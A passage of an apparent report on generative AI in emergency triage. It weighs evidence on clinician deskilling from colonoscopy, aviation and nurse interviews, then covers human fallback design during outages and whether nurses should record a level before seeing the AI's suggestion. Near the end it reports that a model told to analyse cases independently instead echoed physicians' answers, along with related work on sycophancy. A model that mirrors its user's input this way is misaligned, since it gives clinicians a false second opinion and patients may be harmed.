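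## Does working with the system weaken unaided skill?

The experiments on wrong advice tested clinicians on a limited set of cases. A triage nurse may use a generative system for years and then have to triage without it when it stops working. Whether she still can depends on how years of use have affected her judgement.

Experienced nurses risk deskilling, which is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. An example is a nurse who triaged alone for ten years and has spent the last two confirming the system's suggestions. New graduates, and ward nurses who move to triage after the system arrives, risk never-skilling, which is the failure to acquire a skill because the tool did the work during training. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". They point out that clinicians learn by making gradually harder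 decisions under supervision, and a system that always supplies the answer can take those decisions away.

A nurse can also learn the system's errors. Suppose the system usually proposes level 3 for jaw pain without chest pain, and a nurse sees it do so forty times. Most of those patients do have dental problems, and she seldom hears about the ones who don't. When the system is unavailable, she quickly and confidently assigns level 3 to a 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort. Any nurse could do this, but those with no earlier experience to compare with the system's pattern are most at risk. More practice may not help them, since it could reinforce the error.

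In their systematic review, Natali and colleagues found no systematic evidence on how, when or for whom AI causes deskilling in healthcare. All 22 articles they included were interview studies, reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Quality is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

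Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at the centres switched the AI on or off by date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

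In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas to be sure.

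The study was observational, and the centres' workload rose between its two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result. A hurried doctor can easily miss an adenoma, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

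The mix of patients also changed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the expected rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so some differences may have remained.

The fall was also uneven. By the paper's counts, the combined rate at the two centres that started highest fell from 34.6% to 24.6%, while the combined rate at the other two fell from 22.3% to 19.7%. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three, whatever else happens. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this effect, called regression to the mean, could explain the large falls at the best centres.

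The examinations with AI provide another clue. In the second period, doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than the 22.4% without it but below the 28.4% they had achieved before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered. That is possible. But if the tool helps and the doctors still found less with it than they used to find alone, something else may have reduced detection for everyone in those months. (The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.)

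Even if the AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, so they had hardly stopped practising. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue that the doctors' skills were unlikely to have changed for other reasons, but it counts equally against deskilling by AI. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and they cite an experiment in which people using a polyp detector moved their eyes less. That would be much less worrying than a lost skill, because a doctor who has stopped searching hard can presumably start again.

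In one of several letters the journal published in reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who no longer has to watch every frame can pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the automation is absent or misleading.

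In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will start to look for the AI's markings instead of for polyps. This concerns them especially for serrated polyps, where AI brings smaller or less consistent benefits, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. If doctors learned to search as the AI does, its errors could become their habit, and they might overlook these growths even when working alone. The Polish study could not have detected this because its detection rate left out the main kind of serrated growth. In their response, Budzyń and two of his colleagues agreed that the effect might be larger for such growths and said their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

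### Results from Japan and Norway

Two other studies did not find a decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients, half of them examined without AI and matched to similar patients examined with it. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved in their unaided examinations, while those who started lower showed no significant change.

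An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". Three years is more informative than three months, but the doctors at this centre also continued to work without AI in the other rooms, and the analysis excluded examinations by novices. The analysis therefore shows that experienced doctors can keep a skill while they continue to use that skill, which is less reassuring for a department where the system advises on every patient.

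In the Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then entirely without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers defined "inexperienced" doctors as those with between 100 and 1,000 previous colonoscopies. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that does not require a laboratory to confirm an adenoma.

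| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. Mori also co-authored the Polish study, so the two results don't come from rival research groups.

The trial was too small to rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last and first phases was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). An odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the size of the Polish decline. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so that group's result comes mainly from the other four.

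The trial provides even less evidence about never-skilling. For the inexperienced doctors, the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and one might expect them to improve over that time anyway. Nobody in the trial trained without AI over the same months, so the results cannot show whether the AI slowed their learning, helped it or made no difference.

The colonoscopy evidence makes a loss of unaided performance plausible but doesn't establish it. The Polish study deserves less weight than its publicity suggests because its two periods differed in so many ways. The other two studies ran longer or had cleaner designs, but neither tested what happens after years of working only with AI.

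### Pilots and manual flying

People who worry about deskilling often point to aviation, which has a longer history of automation than medicine. In their response to the letters, Budzyń and his colleagues cite *Flying the Needles*, a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Airline pilots must pass simulator tests every six months to ensure that they have not lost skills through using autopilot, according to *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, a news article from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

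This evidence supports the general claim that highly trained people can lose an ability they have handed to a machine, but it provides no estimate for triage. Flying by hand depends heavily on coordination, whereas a triage nurse works mostly by talking, looking and deciding. The part of a pilot's job that most resembles triage is recognising what has gone wrong and choosing what to do next. That judgement might fade faster or more slowly than the ability to control the aircraft, and we cannot tell which from evidence about manual skill.

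### What nurses say about dependence

Two interview studies from China report that some nurses already feel dependent on AI. For one of these, *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 nurses between November 2025 and March 2026. Four worked in emergency care, and all had used some kind of AI at work for at least three months. The nurses feared that handing over reasoning and calculation would weaken their own thinking, and one said she turned to AI unconsciously before thinking for herself. Others made it a rule to think before consulting the AI.

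The same study lists among the system's benefits that instant access to knowledge "effectively masked experience deficits" in junior nurses. That may well benefit the patient being triaged. But a manager who sees a junior nurse perform well with the system cannot tell whether the nurse has learned the job, and may find out only when the system stops.

Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 nurses and eight nurse managers between January and April 2026 for *Value Co‐Creation Between Nurses and Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Several worried that relying on AI for a long time would weaken their reasoning and professional judgement. One manager said she used to read research papers line by line but now often uploads them to an AI tool, and feels less motivated to think independently.

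These are perceptions, and neither study tested anyone's skill. Only six of the 61 participants worked in emergency departments, and many of the generative uses they described were office tasks such as drafting documents and preparing slides. Jia and colleagues also recruited only people who used generative AI at least three times a week, so their sample would have missed nurses who had tried it and given up. A person can feel dependent without getting worse at the job. Getting worse without noticing is more dangerous, and Natali and colleagues warn that deskilling is often imperceptible. A department therefore cannot learn much about its nurses' unaided triage by asking them how confident they feel.

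### Skills that may be worth losing

Some loss of skill is harmless. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told AAMC that he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine". He found the Polish result sobering, but he argues that avoiding AI out of fear would mean accepting the poor care that many patients get now. According to the article, there is little empirical evidence so far of widespread deskilling.

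Wachter's comparison works if the replacement is nearly always available and its mistakes are easy to notice. A nurse with a full waiting room cannot stop to ask for help, as a driver whose navigation fails usually can, and may not notice a wrong triage level. Nurses therefore need to remain able to triage without the system.

That need not apply to every part of triage. A nurse who forgets the exact danger-zone limit for respiratory rate can look it up on the written scale. Getting slightly worse at counting resources would mostly move patients between levels 3, 4 and 5. But the written scale won't make the nurse suspect a heart problem when a woman complains about her jaw. The skill that most needs protecting is recognising a high-risk situation at decision point B, where the system's suggestion is also most tempting because the decision is hard.

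People may also learn from using AI. Natali and colleagues describe systems designed as tutors, and some of the nurses Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that AI helped them organise their thinking. A triage system that prompted a new nurse to ask about exertion whenever a patient had jaw pain might teach the nurse to ask without it, at least if the nurse noticed why the answer mattered. Pedersen and colleagues similarly predicted that the doctors' improvement would last after the AI was gone. Among the inexperienced doctors, detection clearly improved while they had the AI, but the adjusted results show no lasting gain. It would be unwise to rely on a tool to teach if it wasn't designed to.

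### How much of this carries over to triage?

A nurse who triages dozens of patients in a shift gets plenty of practice at talking to them and noticing who looks ill, but practice at choosing a triage level depends on how many levels the nurse chooses without help. Suppose a nurse works three shifts a week and triages six level 2 patients in each. If the system makes a suggestion first for every patient and is available 99.5% of the time, the nurse will decide on a level 2 patient without help about once every 11 weeks. The Polish and Japanese doctors had far more unaided practice than that, so their results may understate the effect on unaided skill in such a department.

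Triage is also a different kind of work from colonoscopy, where the doctor searches an image for growths and the AI points them out. A triage nurse searches by asking questions, so the closest equivalent to moving the eyes less would be asking fewer questions. Nobody has shown that long-term use of a triage system has this effect.

A doctor who misses an adenoma usually never hears about it, and a triage nurse seldom learns what happened to a patient she sent to the waiting room. But colonoscopy clinics can calculate each doctor's detection rate and notice when it falls. Triage has no equally simple and accepted measure of a nurse's unaided accuracy. Once nurses see the system's suggestions, the triage levels they record reflect both their own judgement and the system's, so a nurse's own judgement could decline for years while the department's figures stayed the same or improved.

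None of the triage studies described so far measured nurses' unaided triage before and after a period of working with a system. The study of TriageGO, the predictive tool, covered the periods before and after its introduction, but the nurses had the tool throughout the second period. Sánchez's review doesn't provide this evidence either, because it covers only physicians. Of the nine studies he appraised in detail, only the Polish one examined retained skill. In his rating, the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance comes from single studies or weak designs and is too limited to show how large or lasting the harm is.

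A rough calculation shows how the harm from lost skill could grow with the length of an outage. In the example of a department with 30 level 2 patients a day, suppose that long use of the system makes nurses working alone give too low a level to six more in every hundred of these patients. That figure is borrowed from the Polish study only for illustration. During a five-hour outage, about six level 2 patients would arrive, and the loss of skill would probably affect none of them. During a 24-day ransomware attack, 720 would arrive, and about 43 more of them would get too low a level.

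The loss of skill would also matter when the system is running. The system in that example proposes too low a level for 135 level 2 patients a month. If nurses went from rejecting 70% of those suggestions to rejecting 64%, about eight more patients a month would go to the waiting room with the wrong level.

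## What does a person need in order to serve as the fallback?

A nurse needs more than skill to take over from the system. Even an excellent triage nurse is little use as a backup if the patient's history exists only on a crashed server, or if she alone has to triage forty people. For such situations, engineers in other industries have a rule that a safety-critical function must not depend on one component whose failure nobody can cover.

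NIST (2022), the US standards institute, includes a version of this rule, the single failure criterion, in its guide to engineering secure systems. Under it, an unacceptable loss should occur only if several things malfunction independently. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration regulation, sets a stricter rule for airliners. A failure that would kill many people must be so improbable that nobody expects it in the working life of all aircraft of that type, and even then, no single fault may be able to cause it.

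An emergency department has to keep sorting patients whether or not the software is running. If one wrong suggestion is enough to leave the 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort in the waiting room during a heart attack, the department is breaking the rule.

### Redundancy, fail-safe behaviour and graceful degradation

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function. APSF, a US foundation for the safety of anaesthesia patients, describes a patient who has just lost consciousness and stopped breathing when the anaesthetist finds that the machine will not deliver a breath. In UK guidance, Hartle, Anderson and colleagues say that a self-inflating bag, which a person squeezes by hand, must be immediately available wherever staff may give anaesthesia. ANZCA, the college of anaesthetists for Australia and New Zealand, also requires a reserve oxygen supply on the machine. The bag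 works without electricity or piped gas, so whatever disabled the machine has probably not disabled the bag, but it needs somebody who can use it.

A fail-safe device goes into a harmless state when something goes wrong. Many infusion pumps stop and sound an alarm if they detect air in the tubing, because a pause in the drip is usually less dangerous than air in a vein. Triage has no such state. If a department gave everyone level 2 until the system came back, patients would queue in order of arrival, with some of the sickest at the back.

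Graceful degradation means a system loses some functions but keeps the most important ones. For example, a bedside monitor that loses its link to the nurses' station may still measure the patient's heart rate and sound its own alarm. A triage system could lose the medicine list and still suggest levels from the complaint and vital signs. This is useful if the screen clearly shows what is missing. Otherwise, the nurse gets worse suggestions that look the same as before. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, advised against graceful degradation in computers for this reason and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The FAA allows flight controls to have several modes but requires an alert to the crew whenever the aircraft enters one that significantly worsens its handling.

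A backup can also fail without anyone noticing until they need it. The FAA calls this a latent failure, and its rule generally requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures or, where that is impractical, to limit how long they stay hidden. In anaesthesia, the checks in ANZCA's *Checking anaesthesia delivery systems* (2014) include confirming that a second way to ventilate the patient is immediately available. An emergency department whose nurses can no longer triage unaided has a latent failure too, because nothing looks wrong while the AI is working.

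### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator supervises automatic controls. She observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These tasks usually include taking over in abnormal conditions.

When an operator has to take over from automation, something is probably wrong with the process, and the usual actions may not fix it. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation tends to provide the opposite. After years of watching a machine, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, because physical skills deteriorate without use and seldom-used knowledge is harder to recall. According to Bainbridge, classroom teaching does not solve this because this kind of knowledge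 develops only through use and feedback. She also noted a concern that supervisors of early automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which the next generation would not have.

Operators also need to know what is happening when they take over. Bainbridge reports that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once can use only the minimum of information. The same problem could easily arise at triage. When the AI system goes down, the nurse becomes responsible for the patients already waiting as well as for the next arrival. She will remember who worried her and why if she questioned them all herself, but may remember little beyond their triage levels if she mostly confirmed the AI's suggestions.

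Bainbridge argues from examples in a short paper with no new experiment. Some of her argument fits triage poorly. She cites research showing that people cannot watch attentively for rare events for more than about half an hour, but a triage nurse acts on every patient, and wrong suggestions are not rare. Her point about forgotten skills depends on skills declining, which the colonoscopy studies make plausible but do not establish. Her point about workload is stronger, because even a nurse who has forgotten nothing has more to do when the system stops.

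### Five conditions at the triage desk

Based on this argument and the engineering rule, a human fallback needs five things: current skill, direct access to the information, enough time, authority to disagree and enough colleagues. A department that lacks any one of them may have no fallback.

Current skill means that a nurse can choose the right triage level today without the AI's suggestion, including at decision point B. A certificate earned before the AI system arrived doesn't prove this, and one outstanding nurse cannot cover every shift. Under FAA rules, an airliner that has lost all its engines must be able to land "without requiring exceptional piloting skill or strength". A department should likewise plan around whichever nurse is on duty, including on a Sunday night.

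Direct access means the nurse can get the facts without going through the system. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Ziad Obermeyer, a professor of health policy at Berkeley, points out that models will never have all the information clinicians have, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. The nurse has that information only if she meets the patient, and she has much less of it if a kiosk took the history and its summary has disappeared. Bainbridge mentions a suggestion that plants should show their main readings on directly wired displays and use software only for the details. At triage, the equivalent is a blood-pressure monitor with its own screen, a printed copy of the scale, and a nurse who asks the woman whether she takes a beta blocker.

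The nurse also needs enough time with each patient. During an outage, she has to think of the questions the system would have prompted and write the note it would have drafted. Disagreeing with the system also takes time when it is working. In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a 2026 viewpoint, Pan, Liu and Liu warn that checking a generative system's output can take doctors' attention away from their own reasoning. In an experiment that Bainbridge cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. If a nurse has three minutes per patient and reading the suggestion takes one of them, she has a third less time for questions and observation.

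An actual dispute shows who has the authority to disagree better than an organisation chart does. Scientific American describes one involving Adam Hart, a nurse of 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. He was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's software flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the work, told him to take the woman to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

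Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

Hart had the skill, could see the patient and had enough time to examine her. But he did not have the authority to change the plan, so he could protect her only by refusing an order. The software only raised a flag, which a protocol and a senior colleague turned into an order. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman. The alert also came from a sepsis tool, not a generative triage system. Even if Hart was wrong about the fluids, it is worrying that the dispute was settled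 only because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

At triage, authority means the nurse can enter a level other than the suggested one without asking permission, and can stop waiting when the system becomes slow. She also needs someone to call when a senior colleague prefers the system's suggestion to hers. Pan and colleagues argue that clinicians must be able to modify or override AI suggestions, and that hospitals should monitor whether overrides are appropriate. They wrote about doctors, but the argument applies at least as well to a nurse who makes the decision herself. A manager can take this authority away without changing any written rule, by treating a high rate of agreement with the system as a sign of good work.

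### When the roster assumes the system is working

Having enough staff is the condition a department can most easily lose by accident. Suppose 12 patients an hour arrive on a busy evening, and a nurse needs six minutes to triage each one unaided or four with the system. Unaided, one nurse can triage 10 an hour, so the department needs two nurses. With the system, one nurse can triage 15 an hour, so a manager may reasonably move the second nurse elsewhere.

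The system then stops. The remaining nurse is as skilled as ever, but two more patients arrive each hour than she can triage, and her skill doesn't help those she hasn't seen. After five hours, ten people are waiting for triage, and the last of them will wait an hour. If arrivals also rose by 15%, as they did at the San Diego hospitals near others hit by a cyberattack, the backlog would reach 19 people and the wait nearly two hours.

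These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. Real patients arrive less evenly, which would make the queue worse. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Downtime Toolkit* warns that a hospital's throughput falls as soon as its computers fail, so the department immediately needs extra people who can triage.

Calling in staff from home may cover one evening, but John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that hospitals should plan for 30 days or longer after a ransomware attack. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* says that even the best plans are ineffective if staff don't know them, which limits how much borrowed staff can help.

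Moving staff off a task is less risky when the task can wait. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent now phones patients before a heart procedure. According to Scientific American, the agent saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, or about nine hours a week. If the agent stops, staff can make some of those calls the next day, but they cannot postpone triage in the same way.

Pan and colleagues propose that hospitals use some of the time saved by AI for difficult cases, review and maintaining skills. They acknowledge that they have no outcome data and that poorly funded hospitals may struggle to do this. A triage department would also have to keep enough trained nurses available to handle triage at the pace they work without AI. This staffing reduces the savings a hospital can expect from the system, and any business case should include its cost.

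### What average accuracy hides

The formula for joint error can be extended to include outages. Let *u* be the share of patients who arrive while the system is down. As before, *A* is the system's accuracy, *p* is the nurse's unaided accuracy and *R* is the chance that the nurse follows the system:

$$\text{overall error} = (1-u)\left[R(1-A) + (1-R)(1-p)\right] + u(1-p)$$

Suppose the system is right for 90% of patients and is down for 1% of them. At first, nurses follow it for 70% of patients and are right 80% of the time when they decide alone. Some years later, they follow it for 95% of patients, and their unaided accuracy has fallen to 65%. The last row of the table shows nurses who rely on the system just as heavily but have kept their skill.

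| Nurses | Error while the system runs | Error during an outage | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 70%, unaided accuracy 80% | 13.0% | 20% | 13.1% |
| Follow 95%, unaided accuracy 65% | 11.3% | 35% | 11.5% |
| Follow 95%, unaided accuracy 80% | 10.5% | 20% | 10.6% |

Overall error falls from 13.1% to 11.5% between the first row and the second, but errors during an outage rise. If 100 patients arrive during an outage, which takes about 16 hours in a department with 150 patients a day, the nurses would give 35 of them the wrong level, up from 20 in the first row. A manager who looks only at the average would miss this and conclude that triage has become safer.

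This does not show in the average because so few patients arrive during outages. Among 10,000 patients, nurses make about 173 fewer errors than before with the 9,900 who arrive while the system is running, and 15 more with the 100 who arrive during outages. Even in a year with a 30-day outage, when about 8% of patients would arrive while the system was down, overall error would still be lower for the less skilled nurses, at 13.2% compared with 13.6%. Overall error would rise only if outages affected more than about 10% of patients.

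The second row has fewer errors and would be better than the first if all errors did equal harm. But outage errors are concentrated in the same period, when doctors may also be working without records and test results and are less able to correct a wrong triage level. The formula also leaves out the queue and counts under-triage and over-triage alike. A department should therefore measure error during outages separately instead of adding it to the average.

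Comparing the second and third rows is more useful because it separates the effect of losing skill from that of relying on the system. Nurses who keep their skill make about 89 fewer errors per 10,000 patients than equally reliant nurses who have lost it. Ordinary days account for about 74 of the 89, so in this example most of the benefit of preserving skill comes while the system is running.

All these inputs are illustrative, and no study has shown a fall in triage accuracy from 80% to 65%. The formula also assumes that nurses perform as well in an outage as they would alone on a quiet day. If Bainbridge was right about workload, this assumption makes all three rows too optimistic.

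### Would a better system make the fallback a waste?

Keeping nurses able to triage unaided costs money that could pay for more beds or shorter waits. If the system becomes good enough, a hospital might reasonably ask why it should maintain a worse alternative. Suppose the system is right for 99% of patients, and nurses follow it for 95% of patients and judge the rest themselves with 80% accuracy. The error rate while the system is running then falls to about 2%, and roughly half of those errors come from the 5% of patients the nurses judge themselves.

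Bainbridge raised a strong objection to using people as checkers. She described the monitor's job as impossible because, if a company installs a computer to replace inadequate human judgement, it makes little sense to ask a human to judge the computer's decisions. A triage nurse can still notice signs the system never received, such as sweating or grey skin, but her general opinion becomes less useful as the system improves.

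The objection is much weaker against using people as replacements for the system. During an outage, the alternative to a nurse who triages 80% of patients correctly is no triage at all, so the system's accuracy on other days doesn't matter. Greater accuracy doesn't make outages rarer, because they also depend on the network, the supplier and the hospital's own computers. An outage would raise these nurses' error rate from 2% to 20% with the better system, compared with 10.5% to 20% with the old one.

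A hospital also cannot restore the skill on demand. Natali and colleagues warn that organisations become fragile as they come to rely on AI and people forget how to work without it. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. A hospital may therefore spend more on training per outage as outages become less frequent.

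The objection could one day be right. A hospital would have little need for nurses who can triage alone if it had other ways to triage and could show that losing them all at once was as improbable as the FAA requires a catastrophic failure to be. A single commercial service that is down for even a few hours a year falls far short of that standard.

### A second model, a vital-signs score or diversion

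A second model is the most obvious technical backup. If it comes from a different supplier, or runs on the hospital's own computers, it can take over when the first supplier has an outage. NIST recommends such diversity to reduce the risk of common-cause failure, but notes that it adds cost and uncertainty. Hellström (2024), of the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, warns that dependencies can undermine backups in nuclear reactors. Two models may share a network, a power supply and a faulty medicine list. They may also make the same mistakes, as the six models in the conversation study tended to. A second model is therefore useful during short outages but offers weak protection against a triage level that is plausible but wrong. It also gives nurses even less unaided practice.

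A simple vital-signs score has the opposite strengths. A nurse can work it out with a pencil, without relying on a supplier or a network. UK hospitals use one called the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2), which gives points for abnormal readings such as a fast heart rate or low oxygen. It is good at finding patients who are already deteriorating physically. But the woman with the jaw discomfort would get one point for her heart rate of 96 and none for her breathing or oxygen, far too few to suggest an emergency.

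Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, described the same limitation to Scientific American. Her unit tried a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and managers told the nurses it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that those readings change late in such a stroke, after signs the sensor didn't measure, such as slurred speech or difficulty waking the patient. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage. A score can support a nurse during an outage, and it may flag a very sick patient whom she has underestimated, but someone still has to recognise a dangerous complaint when the readings are normal.

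The remaining option is to send patients elsewhere. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut down automatically when doing so is cheap and simple, but that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to continue. An emergency department is more like the aircraft. It can divert ambulances to other hospitals, which may give a short-staffed triage desk time to catch up, but the patients already in the waiting room still need someone to watch them, and others will keep walking in, as the woman with the jaw discomfort did. The diverted ambulances also add to the queue at the next hospital, which may be dealing with the same outage.

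## How should the triage workflow be arranged?

The main choice is when the nurse sees the system's suggested triage level. In a suggestion-first order, the system proposes a level and the nurse accepts or changes it. In a simultaneous order, the suggestion appears while the nurse is still questioning the patient. In a nurse-first order, the nurse records a level before seeing the suggestion, then uses the suggestion as a check. Nurse-first is the best choice for a department that must be able to triage without the system, but experiments don't show that it makes decisions more accurate when the system is available.

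### What happens when people answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the closest comparison of showing AI answers before and after people give their own. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight saw them only after giving their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. That difference is small and could be due to chance (P = 0.07). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no extra time.

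The radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

The effect on accuracy depends on how good the AI is. For the findings on which experts usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues report these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
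| Radiologist and AI at once | 96% correct | 62% correct |
| Radiologist first | 94% correct | 66% correct |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer, rather than after, raises accuracy by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. If *A* is the share of AI answers that are right, the two orders are equally accurate when 0.02*A* = 0.04(1 − *A*), so *A* is two-thirds. With a more accurate AI, showing its answer at once produces more correct decisions. These differences are within the study's margin of error, so the two-thirds figure is very rough. Still, a method that makes people follow less advice will reduce accuracy when most of the advice is good.

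Physicians showed a similar pattern in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). Seventy US physicians worked on difficult written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who wrote their own answers first scored 75% before seeing the model's opinion and 82% afterwards. Those who consulted the model from the start scored 85%, and the difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the test most like a triage decision, physicians who consulted the model from the start did 8.9 percentage points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

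Answering first also took slightly longer, 688 seconds per case compared with 631. This difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. The same proportional increases would add roughly 30 to 45 seconds to a five-minute triage.

Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions, meaning devices that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of them in an online experiment with 199 people who had no special expertise. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds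 for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

| When the AI was wrong | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing devices | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

The three devices recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Across all the questions, they made no difference to accuracy, and none was clearly better than the others. Participants rated the system as more complex with the devices. Those who trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, so a department shouldn't choose a design simply because its nurses like it best.

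These drawbacks are typical. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which the forcing devices that best reduced overreliance also tended to be the most frustrating. *Who Does What?*, a review of how people use language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing devices could worsen automation bias.

Having the nurse record a triage level before seeing the AI's suggestion suits triage better than a fixed wait or a button, since the nurse has to choose a level anyway. A fixed 30-second wait makes little sense when patients are queuing. If nurses had to press a button to see the suggestion, they would probably press it for the hardest patients and so get unaided practice only on the easy ones.

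The case for the nurse-first order therefore depends mainly on what happens when the system fails. In the earlier example, a nurse who always saw the suggestion first triaged a level 2 patient without help about once every 11 weeks. In the nurse-first order, the same nurse would do so 18 times a week. The department would also have a continuous record of its nurses' unaided decisions, and if the system stopped, it would lose only a second opinion.

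### Keeping the second opinion independent

The system is of little use as a check if it simply agrees with the nurse. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it did not reliably do so. When the model had seen the physician's answers, its own overlapped completely with them in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not.

As the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) indicates, a clinician's input can make a model's advice better or worse. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an idea to test, recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either is given the other's. For triage, this means that the software should not receive the nurse's triage level at all, because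 instructing it to ignore the level is not enough.

Wong and Wong propose that the nurse triage as usual while their Hong Kong system analyses a copy of the triage note in the background. The system raises no alert for most patients. If it suspects under-triage, it alerts a senior nurse, who can confirm the level or make it more urgent. The system's processing time of about a minute matters less because the patient already has a triage level.

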